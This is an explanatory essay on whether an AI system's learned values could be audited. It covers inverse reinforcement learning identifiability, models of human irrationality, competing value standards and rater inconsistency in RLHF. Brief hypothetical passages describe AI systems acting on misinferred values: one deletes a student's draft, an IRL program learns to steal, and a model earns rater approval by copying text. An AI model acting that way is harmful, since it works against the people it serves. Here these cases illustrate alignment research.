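| Person's θ | 90 staples | 50 of each (old menu) | 60 of each (new menu) | Best on old menu | Best on new menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81 | 50 | 60 | 90 staples | 90 staples |
| 0.40 | 54 | 50 | 60 | 90 staples | 60 of each |

A robot that has mistaken the second person for the first will still make 90 staples for her. Its regret was zero on the old menu and is 6 on the new one. If a rule limited regret to 5, the robot would pass an audit that tested only the old menu and fail on the new one, even though neither the robot nor what the person wants has changed. More testing on the old menu would not help, because every test would give the same result.

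An auditor who suspected this could offer the second person some new choices. If she prefers 60 of each to 90 staples, her θ must be above 1/3. If she prefers 57 of each to 90 staples, it must be above 0.367, and if she prefers 90 staples to 51 of each, it must be below 0.433. After these three offers the auditor still doesn't know that θ is 0.40, but can predict her choice between 90 staples and any mixed batch of fewer than 51 or more than 57 of each. For mixed batches in between, a robot that chose wrongly would lose her at most 6 units of reward. The auditor could therefore use the set of reward functions that remain, without identifying the true one.

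### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh turned this kind of questioning into a general method. They assumed an experimenter who can decide what every action leads to and can see what the agent would do in every state. The method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, keeping the winners of each round to find the best and the losers to find the worst. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent refuses. The α at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

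Each round halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of about 0.01, the method needs about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the rest. An experimenter with enough control can therefore identify a perfectly rational agent's reward function, apart from its units. This is a strong objection to the premise, and it appeared well before 2020. But each of the 27 environments can involve a decision in all 1,000 states, so a human subject would have to make far more than 27 decisions.

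Amin and Singh thought it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter could change the environment however they liked, so they also tested a weaker one who could only build walls in a maze. The maze was a simulated grid of 100 squares, with one worth 10, five worth 1, and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. When the program chose each new maze to be as informative as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly drawn mazes, it was still about 0.97, nearly as large as the smaller reward. A large amount of varied data is therefore a poor substitute for well-chosen data. The agents in this experiment were simulated and perfectly rational, so we can infer little from the result about how many mazes a person would need.

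*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person brings the same general preferences to every task, such as courtesy on the road, and that each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. An experimenter who can set the task rewards can raise or lower them until the person changes her choice, and so measure her general preferences against them without changing the surroundings. Because the task rewards are in known units, this method also determines the scale of the general preferences, leaving only an added constant undetermined.

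An auditor could try this with money, by paying someone a little more each time to park the less courteous way. But the payment is a known task reward only if the auditor knows how much the person values money compared with courtesy. For a real person, that is part of what the auditor is trying to find out.

The same paper has a weaker result for tasks the observer does not choose. If every task is the same, the observer learns no more than from one, so Amin and colleagues could not guarantee identifying the reward function. They instead proved a limit on the number of mistakes. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than a set amount. The number of corrections grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of features in the reward function. A regulator might find a cap on mistakes more useful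 than an estimate of someone's values, but this cap is loose, since with 100 features the square alone is 10,000. The theorem also gives no date by which the mistakes will end.

### When choices are partly random

The results so far assume that people always take the best action. A common alternative assumption is that they are noisily rational, meaning they take better actions more often but sometimes take worse ones. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses a model in which a number λ sets the amount of noise. The agent almost always takes the best action when λ is near zero, and chooses each action about equally often when λ is large.

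Noise can make identification easier, because the frequency of a person's mistakes indicates how much reward she loses by them. If λ is 1, the person with a θ of 0.10 makes two staples about 61% of the time, and the person with a θ of 0.40 does so about 40% of the time. An auditor could tell them apart on the original menu by watching for long enough. This works only if the auditor knows λ, since a person with a θ of 0.10 and a λ of 4 would make each choice as often as the second person.

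The staples example has a single decision with no future. When actions have later consequences, the confusion between path and breakfast comes back. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a given environment and a fully known policy π, the reward functions that fit are those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Here v can be any function of the state. It stands for the total value of being in a state, and the policy gives no direct information about it. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 10 numbers free.

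The last two terms of the formula resemble potential shaping, but they depend on the probabilities in the present environment, so a second environment helps. Cao and colleagues showed that the policies of two agents with the same reward function are enough to recover it up to a constant, if the agents differ sufficiently in their discount factors or in what their actions lead to. In the example of the man on his way to work, the roadworks would reveal whether he loves breakfast or the path. Observing a less patient man with the same tastes would also reveal this. With a discount factor of 0.4, breakfast at the end of the path is worth only 4, so a breakfast lover would take the road.

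The paper defines "sufficiently" exactly, and an auditor could check the condition in advance by solving a set of linear equations for the two environments. If the environments differ only slightly, they may pass this check and still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated policy then produce large errors in the reward function. Cao and colleagues also assume that the complete policy is known, which in practice means seeing the person act many times in every state, including states she would normally avoid.

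This theorem was not available to a regulator in 2019, but economists had worked on the same problem for decades. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the noisily rational model is the same as one that econometricians use to infer, for example, what workers want from the job offers they accept. The classical identification result in econometrics dates from 2002 and uses an "anchor action", an action whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. With 10 states, the anchor supplies the 10 missing numbers. An economist can often use "buy nothing" as the anchor and set its reward to zero by convention. It is harder to name an action that is worth the same to a care-home resident whether she is well, in pain or lost, so an audit of values would depend heavily on the anchor assumption.

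Later work has been less optimistic about removing all the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise the ambiguity that remains for perfectly rational agents and for two kinds of noisily rational agent, with rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They point out that a wrong reward function may do no harm if IRL is used only to imitate someone, but that it has to be right if the aim is to find out what the person wants. They doubt that anyone could realistically eliminate the ambiguity for that second purpose outside very narrow domains.

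All the results above assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive evidence that people instead discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for roughly 1/(1 + t) of its full value. In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. They prove that IRL generally cannot learn enough from people who discount this way to identify the correct optimal policy, so an auditor could be left unsure what the robot ought to do.

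### The control an auditor would have needed

Before 2020, an auditor who wanted to use these methods would have needed to experiment on the person whose values the robot was meant to learn. A developer's log of her past behaviour would rarely have been enough, because it records only the choices her life happened to offer. The auditor would have had to change what her actions led to, make sure she understood the change, and observe her decisions in states she seldom reached. Her preferences would also have had to stay the same throughout the experiments.

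The experiments would have had to vary everything that the person in the office-supplies example cares about. If she also minds what colour her staples are, offers that leave out colour won't reveal this preference, and the auditor's estimate of θ will look complete when it isn't. Amin and Singh's guarantee covers a fixed list of states and a reward for each, and somebody has to draw up that list before the first experiment.

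This is feasible for paperclips and staples. An auditor in 2017 could have put a few dozen offers to a willing person and estimated her θ closely, assuming that she chose rationally. A regulator could have written the offers and the required precision into a rule. For a care robot, the same method would require offering a resident gambles whose worst outcome might be a fall or a fire, which no auditor could do in earnest. The auditor could instead ask her what she would choose if offered such gambles, but would then need separate evidence that her answers match what she would do.

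## Why behaviour does not separate what people want from their mistakes

Methods for recovering a reward function from choices usually assume that the person is perfectly rational or makes only random mistakes. But people also err consistently in one direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

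Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that mistakes make an agent's preferences ambiguous in a way that a rational agent's are not. Observing a rational agent in enough different environments removes the harmful part of the ambiguity about what it wants. If the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, no number of environments is guaranteed to remove it.

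### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair. One part is a reward function R, and the other is a planner p, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's errors and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer has to infer p and R from π. The paper assumes that the observer knows the environment completely and knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer can therefore already predict every action, and watching the person would add no information. Any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly.

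The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. The smoker's behaviour therefore fits a reward function under which he loves cigarettes, one under which he hates them, and one under which he cares only about collecting stamps.

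The theorem still applies if we ask a person what he wants, because his policy covers every situation, including being questioned. A planner can produce mistaken or insincere answers as easily as any other action.

Nobody believes that a real person has a planner like the one in the proof. The theorem shows only that the observer needs some assumption about the planner, which is unsurprising. For an audit, it matters more whether a weak assumption that everyone could accept would be enough.

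### Bad explanations that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and a way to reverse any pair that fits. The table applies them to the smoker, starting with the explanation most people would find sensible.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational, but weak against cravings | Health counts for more than cigarettes | He wants to stop, but gives in |
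| Indifferent: produces his actual behaviour from any reward function | Zero for everything | He wants nothing, and smokes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do each thing he does, for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |
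| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward function, with every sign changed | He wants to ruin his health, and smoking is one of the few things he gets right |

The result of an audit would depend on which of these pairs it used. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the man never makes a mistake, so a robot that copied all his habits would score zero regret. Under the sensible pair, the same robot would add to its regret every time it lit a cigarette for him.

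Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that a robot that doesn't know which reward function is correct can't rely on playing safe. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Every reward function R has a reverse, −R. If we measure value under R, a policy's regret under R is the distance from its value to the best possible value, and its regret under −R is the distance from its value to the worst. These two distances add up to the full range between best and worst, so at least one is at least half that range.

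In the paperclips and staples example, a person with a θ of 0.3 values 90 staples at 63, the mixed batch at 50 and 90 paperclips at 27. If the robot makes the staples, its regret is 0 if she wants what these values imply and 36 if she wants the reverse. The corresponding regrets are 13 and 23 for the mixed batch, and 36 and 0 for the paperclips. The two regrets for each option add up to 36, the range of her values, so every choice risks a regret of at least 18.

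This is a worst case, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the reversed reward function is likely. An auditor could dismiss it by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, but that assumption could not come from the behaviour, which fits both reward functions.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They showed that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be.

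If a short program describes a planner and a reward function that fit the smoker's behaviour, adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for his policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these pairs are close to the minimum complexity. For the greedy pair, the lines only check whether an action is the one he would take, and award 1 or 0. Reversing the sensible pair is just as easy, because it takes only two minus signs.

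These results depend on the programming language. An invented language could use the single symbol "0" for the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest. The paper therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, in which the steps above need only short programs. Ordinary languages seem to satisfy this, but how to define a reasonable language in general is an open problem.

Two explanations of a person's behaviour count as similarly complex if their program lengths differ by no more than some constant, but even small differences can matter. Under the usual preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 10-bit gap gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. Another reasonable programming language might reverse that gap, so a regulator who relied on it would be making conclusions about what people want depend on the choice of language.

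Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. One of their reasons is that a full account of human error has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to include both facts. They also point out that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that a long search for a simple theory of human rationality has failed. This evidence is suggestive, but somebody might still find a simple one.

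| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| Every robot policy has at least half the maximum regret under some reward function | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" languages |
| A pair and its reverse are about equally simple | Proved for "reasonable" languages |
| The sensible pair is far from the simplest | Conjectured |

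The problem for an audit remains even if the conjecture is false and the sensible pair is among the simplest. The reverse of that pair would be about as simple, and a robot that acted on the reverse would do the opposite of what the person wants.

Other measures of simplicity have the same weakness. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair close to the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that it would allow other degenerate pairs, such as one that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

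### What a rule would have had to add

Two auditors assessing a home robot that keeps a smoker supplied with cigarettes might disagree about whether it is giving him what he values or helping him make a mistake. They could still agree about everything he has done and everything he would do in any other situation, so more observation of his behaviour could not settle their dispute.

To separate what people want from their mistakes, the requirement would have to include a model of human irrationality. For example, a rule might tell auditors to treat a choice as an error if the person had planned not to make it and made it only when temptation was close. A regulator could have written this rule before 2020, and two auditors applying it to the same records might well have agreed. The rule would then be auditable, but it would also decide in advance much of what counts as the right values. If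 the model were wrong about a smoker, a robot could pass the audit and still act against what he wants.

A ban on manipulation would need a model of this kind too. If the robot shows the man advertisements and he smokes more, he may be rational and want more cigarettes after seeing advertisements, or the advertisements may have overridden what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations fit the same behaviour.

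They also consider evidence from inside a person's head. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the two reward functions are opposites. Someone who could read her decision procedure could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. This would work only if the reader knew what each part of the procedure stood for, and in a person those parts are in the brain.

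### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the problem can't be hopeless in practice, since people routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree. But their theorems also apply to human observers, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A regulator who could write down the shared assumptions would have the missing model.

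Evans and colleagues had already written a program that models some of these mistakes. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes a reward especially tempting when it is close. It also distinguishes "naive" people, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, from "sophisticated" people, who do. The program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error are, given what the person did.

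In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. The program infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive, preferring the café from a distance but giving in to temptation near the doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with human judges. In the most relevant test, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking a long detour to reach the café without passing the doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 judges (54%) thought so too, although a simple count of choices would have favoured doughnuts. A split of 27 to 23 could easily arise by chance, so the test is weak evidence that people share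 assumptions about such cases.

Another experiment, with 120 people, gave clearer results. The judges favoured the explanation that the person had given in to temptation or was avoiding it, but they had already seen evidence that the person preferred the café and knew that the person had accurate information. When 71 other people saw similar routes without this background, they more often suggested that the person had a false belief, such as thinking a closed shop was open, or simply preferred one of the shops. People's agreement about what counts as a mistake therefore seems to depend partly on what they already know about the person.

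The program could find these biases because its designers had listed them. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard for its answers, and said finding alternatives was a priority for further work. An auditor in 2015 would have had no independent way to check whether the program and the judges were right about what Alice preferred.

Later work supports the idea that a known bias need not prevent an observer from inferring what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in another. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer where it is.

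*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) goes further for single yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, giving conditions under which an observer can identify exactly how a person trades off two kinds of mistake, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20% behaves as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. But if she mistakes every 10% chance for a 20% one, an auditor who used the true chances would wrongly conclude that she considers a missed case nine times as bad. Such results must therefore assume some limit on how the person can err, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

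### Learning the mistakes from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn human biases along with the reward function, since it may be impossible to list them all. The program used a neural network as the planner. Because of the impossibility theorem, the method had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

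The experiment simulated people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some were rational. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid them, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The program inferred the reward functions from 8,000 examples of behaviour. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by following the inferred reward functions.

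Averaged over all the simulated people, assuming perfect rationality gave 67% of the available reward, and assuming noisy rationality gave 80%. Learning the planner gave about 90% when the program had the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples. When it had none of them but began with a planner trained to be rational, it got about 85%. Without that starting point, it got around zero, as expected from the reversed pair, because nothing in the data showed whether people were seeking rewards or avoiding them.

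The neural network also introduced errors. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact model also did well for most of the biased people, as long as they made no random errors. But it recovered only 9% for an otherwise rational person who made random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to compromise between learning from data and building in known biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

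The experiments used simulation partly because it supplied a known reward function to compare with the inferred one. An auditor of a real product would not have had a known reward function. The better-performing method also needs examples with known rewards, so the auditor would have to know what people want in thousands of cases before the audit begins.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Steinhardt that a wrong model of how people err can lead to arbitrarily bad results. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late after several sleepless nights because she underestimated the work. An observer who explains all behaviour by a weakness for immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An AI system that acted on this inference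 might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a care-home resident does dull exercises for 99 days so that she can walk in the garden on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys the exercises predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has her goal right but is slightly wrong about her patience may predict less well, in which case an auditor who chose the more accurate model would choose the wrong values.

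In Shah and colleagues' results for a rational simulated person, choosing the version of their program that best predicted behaviour would have meant choosing nearly the worst reward function. That version, which lacked the rational starting point, predicted 72% of the person's moves in new grids with different walls, but its inferred reward function earned less than 3% of the available reward. Versions with the rational starting point predicted only about 63% of the moves but earned more than 85% of the reward.

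Skalse and Abate (2024) determine how accurate the model of human behaviour has to be for the standard models in inverse reinforcement learning. They consider an observer who assumes one model while the person follows another. The assumed model is robust to this mismatch if every reward function the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one, meaning it has the same optimal policies or ranks all policies in the same order.

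| Observer's assumption | Mismatch that still gives the right optimal policies | Mismatch that still gives the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any in which the person sometimes takes every action, but takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong estimate of the amount of noise |

Both assumptions also fail if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found that even a small mistake about either can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function. For example, the man who loves breakfast walks to work by the road if his discount factor is 0.4. An auditor who assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that breakfast is worth less than 5.6 to him, although it is worth 10.

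Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. A regulator would therefore have had reason to demand better models, but could not have assumed that a nearly correct model was good enough.

The most lenient condition in the table is that people usually do what is best for them. If they do, an observer who assumes noisy rationality can learn the right optimal policies without knowing the exact pattern of their mistakes. A regulator could have limited a requirement to decisions of that kind. But the smoker lights a cigarette nearly every evening, so the condition holds for him only if he values smoking. The auditor would have to decide whether his habit is a value or a mistake before knowing whether the requirement applied to him.

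## The missing reference standard for human values

An auditor who could read a system's learned reward function exactly would still need an accepted statement of the right values to compare it with. Before 2020, there were several very different candidates for that statement, and they often conflicted.

### Five standards for one payment

Suppose a household robot manages a retired man's money. He has £200 to spare this month, and he usually spends his spare money on online poker. If asked, he says he would like to give the £200 to his grandson. He doesn't know that his roof is about to leak, and would want to repair it if he did. He has also promised to repay £200 that a neighbour lent him. His village expects every household to help pay for local funerals, and there is one this week.

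| Reference standard | What it consists of | Where the £200 should go |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | What he chooses | Poker |
| Stated preferences | What he says he wants | His grandson |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well | The roof |
| Moral principles | What he ought to do, such as keeping promises | The neighbour |
| Community norms | What the people around him expect | The funeral |

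A robot that puts a man's poker playing first passes the audit only if the standard is his revealed preferences. The regulator has to choose the standard, so better instruments would not help the auditor.

Revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, are the easiest to observe, and economists have long experience with them. But even if an auditor could filter out people's mistakes, some of the remaining choices would be meant to hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want very little, so a robot could score perfectly by satisfying those few wants while leaving them neglected. Stated preferences let someone disown a habit such as playing poker, but they depend on how the question is worded.

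Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew everything relevant. They correct for ignorance, but nobody can observe them, so two auditors might predict them differently. A well-informed person can also still want to do harm. Moral principles can rule out harmful wants, but people who reason carefully disagree about which principles are right. An auditor can document a community's norms more easily, but a community can agree on something cruel.

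Researchers had different standards in mind. In a 2017 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, a writer who had attended a workshop on beneficial AI reported that researchers typically explained "value-aligned" as aligned with the user's values. Russell, by contrast, had written of the values of the human race. One writer's conversations are weak evidence, but the published literature shows similar confusion. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

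### A robot that correctly learns to steal

IRL and assistance games both use the person's own reward function as the standard. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, showed what can go wrong with this standard in an imaginary shop, ShopWorld. An agent enters with $50 and finds a trinket that costs $30 and is worth 60 to the agent. It can buy the trinket, leave without it, or walk out without paying. The shop catches a thief with probability p, and the penalty for being caught is 100.

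Buying the trinket is worth 60 − 30 = 30. If a thief who is caught keeps the trinket, stealing is worth 60 − 100p on average. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, theft pays when

60 − 100p > 30, which means p < 0.3

If the shop takes the trinket back, the threshold falls to about 0.19.

Suppose p is 0.1, so that stealing is worth 50 and buying 30. Agents that maximise their reward will steal. An IRL program that observes them and correctly infers their reward function will learn to steal too. Under that function, its regret is zero if it steals and 20 if it buys. A rule that limited regret to 5 would therefore pass the program only if it stole.

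To have the robot learn from honest shoppers instead, a developer would have to decide who is honest, which requires a view about theft that does not come from the demonstrations. Paying doesn't show that a shopper is honest, because a would-be thief also pays in a well-guarded shop, where stealing is worth only 10 if p is 0.5.

An honest shopper's reward function must include an extra penalty for stealing. To prevent theft in a shop with no guards, this penalty has to be more than 30. For someone who cannot afford the trinket, and whose only honest option is to leave with nothing, it has to be more than 60. A regulator could require a penalty of that size, but the figure would come from a rule that nobody should steal. The auditor would be checking the robot against that rule instead of against what shoppers want.

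Arnold and colleagues concluded that designers should represent norms explicitly. They also noted that researchers kept asking how to test an autonomous system's ethics but had produced "few spelled-out programs" for doing so. IEEE's committee had reported a similar gap in certification a few months earlier.

### Combining the values of many people

A self-driving car or a hospital system affects many people at once, so a standard based on individual preferences also needs a way to combine them. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected preferences through a website, where visitors saw a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and chose which of two groups it should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions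 from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America.

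These results also show some agreement. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues found that none of these characteristics split people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

But a car has to trade these preferences off against one another, so their strength matters as well as their direction. Suppose people in countries A and B both give 2 points to each extra life saved, but people in A give 3 points to sparing a child over a pensioner and people in B give 1. Both countries prefer to spare the young and to save more lives. But if the choice is between one child and two pensioners, country A's weights favour the child and country B's favour the pensioners. A regulator would have to decide whose weights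 to use, or how to average them.

The visitors had also chosen to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

A perfect survey would not remove the problem, because majority preferences can form a loop. Suppose three care-home residents share a robot for an hour:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
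|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Music | Cards | A walk |
| Ben | Cards | A walk | Music |
| Cora | A walk | Music | Cards |

Of three people, two prefer music to cards, two prefer cards to a walk, and two prefer a walk to music. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to give music a higher number than cards, cards a higher number than a walk, and a walk a higher number than music.

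Arrow's impossibility theorem, from economics, shows that no method of combining individual rankings can avoid every problem of this kind while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thought that AI systems might escape this result, partly because the theorem does not allow comparisons of how strongly different people feel. If Ann cared far more about music than the others cared about anything, an auditor who knew this could choose music.

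Eckersley was more concerned about theorems in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people exist and how well they live. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a population A whose members all have excellent lives. In population A+, those people are slightly better off, and there are also a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. A+ seems no worse than A. Population B is the same size as A+, but everyone in it is equally well off, and slightly better off than the people added in A+. If equality matters enough, B is no worse than A+. Population C is B with every life slightly improved, so C is better than B. But the lives in C are still barely worth living, so most people would say that A is at least as good as C. Together, these judgements imply that C is better than itself.

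Eckersley argued that learning from people does not solve this problem, because the people who supervise a system will make the same conflicting judgements when they compare outcomes in pairs. He proposed that systems should remain uncertain about which outcome is better. He proved that even then, in a loop of n judgements, there is at least one that the system violates with a probability of at least 1/n. Arrhenius's loop has four judgements, so no system could meet a requirement to respect each of them with 90% probability.

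This would rarely matter when auditing a care robot, which does not decide how many people exist. It matters more for a system that allocates a health budget, one of Eckersley's examples.

### Why agreement between raters is not enough

A simpler reference standard is the judgment of human raters, as in the eye-disease example. Developers of language models were using ratings by 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations or summaries of a text and asked them to pick the best. The researchers used the answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts which text people will prefer, and then trained a language model to score well on it.

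Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when judging tone and summary quality, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on tone and 46% on summaries. They noted that such questions have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the options are similar.

Even if every question had a right answer, the rate at which raters agree would set only a maximum on their accuracy. Suppose two raters agree 60% of the time. At best, both are right whenever they agree and one is right whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy is at most 80%. There is no minimum, because two raters who always agree may always be wrong.

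In the experiment, the hired raters preferred the trained model's summaries to ones people had written, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. They warned that a good score from the same raters "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

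Raters are still inconsistent in recent data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words.

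Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, so an auditor's results could depend on which raters were included. The more consistent raters tended to see more harm, but their consistency doesn't show they were right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give very consistent ratings of the wrong thing.

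People also disagree with themselves over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons between two answers after three days, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, but the researchers considered the weaker preferences too unreliable to use when they tested models.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, also discarded 15% of its samples because the raters could not reach a consensus. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner data, but an auditor who did the same would leave out the contested questions, which a test of values most needs to cover.

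### Could a convention have filled the gap?

Auditors in other fields check figures that have no single right answer. A company's annual profit, for example, depends on how its accountants spread the cost of equipment over time. Spreading the cost of a £100,000 machine over five years takes £20,000 off each year's profit, while spreading it over ten years takes off £10,000. Nothing about the machine determines a single correct profit. An accounting standard limits the methods a company may use, and an auditor checks whether the company has followed the standard.

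Fairness testing works similarly. Since 1978, US federal agencies have used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb for hiring. They generally treat a procedure as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. Eckersley mentions proofs that different ideas of fairness can conflict, but the agencies could still choose one measure and a threshold.

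Governments have even agreed on ways to put numbers on human life. Eckersley notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency bases its "value of a statistical life" on what people will pay to avoid small risks. The UK's National Health Service weights each year of life by its quality, so four years at half quality count as two years at full quality.

These examples show that the lack of a natural ground truth did not by itself make values impossible to audit. A regulator could have told auditors to use one set of values as the standard, but some body would have needed the authority to choose those values, and the people affected would have had to accept its choice.

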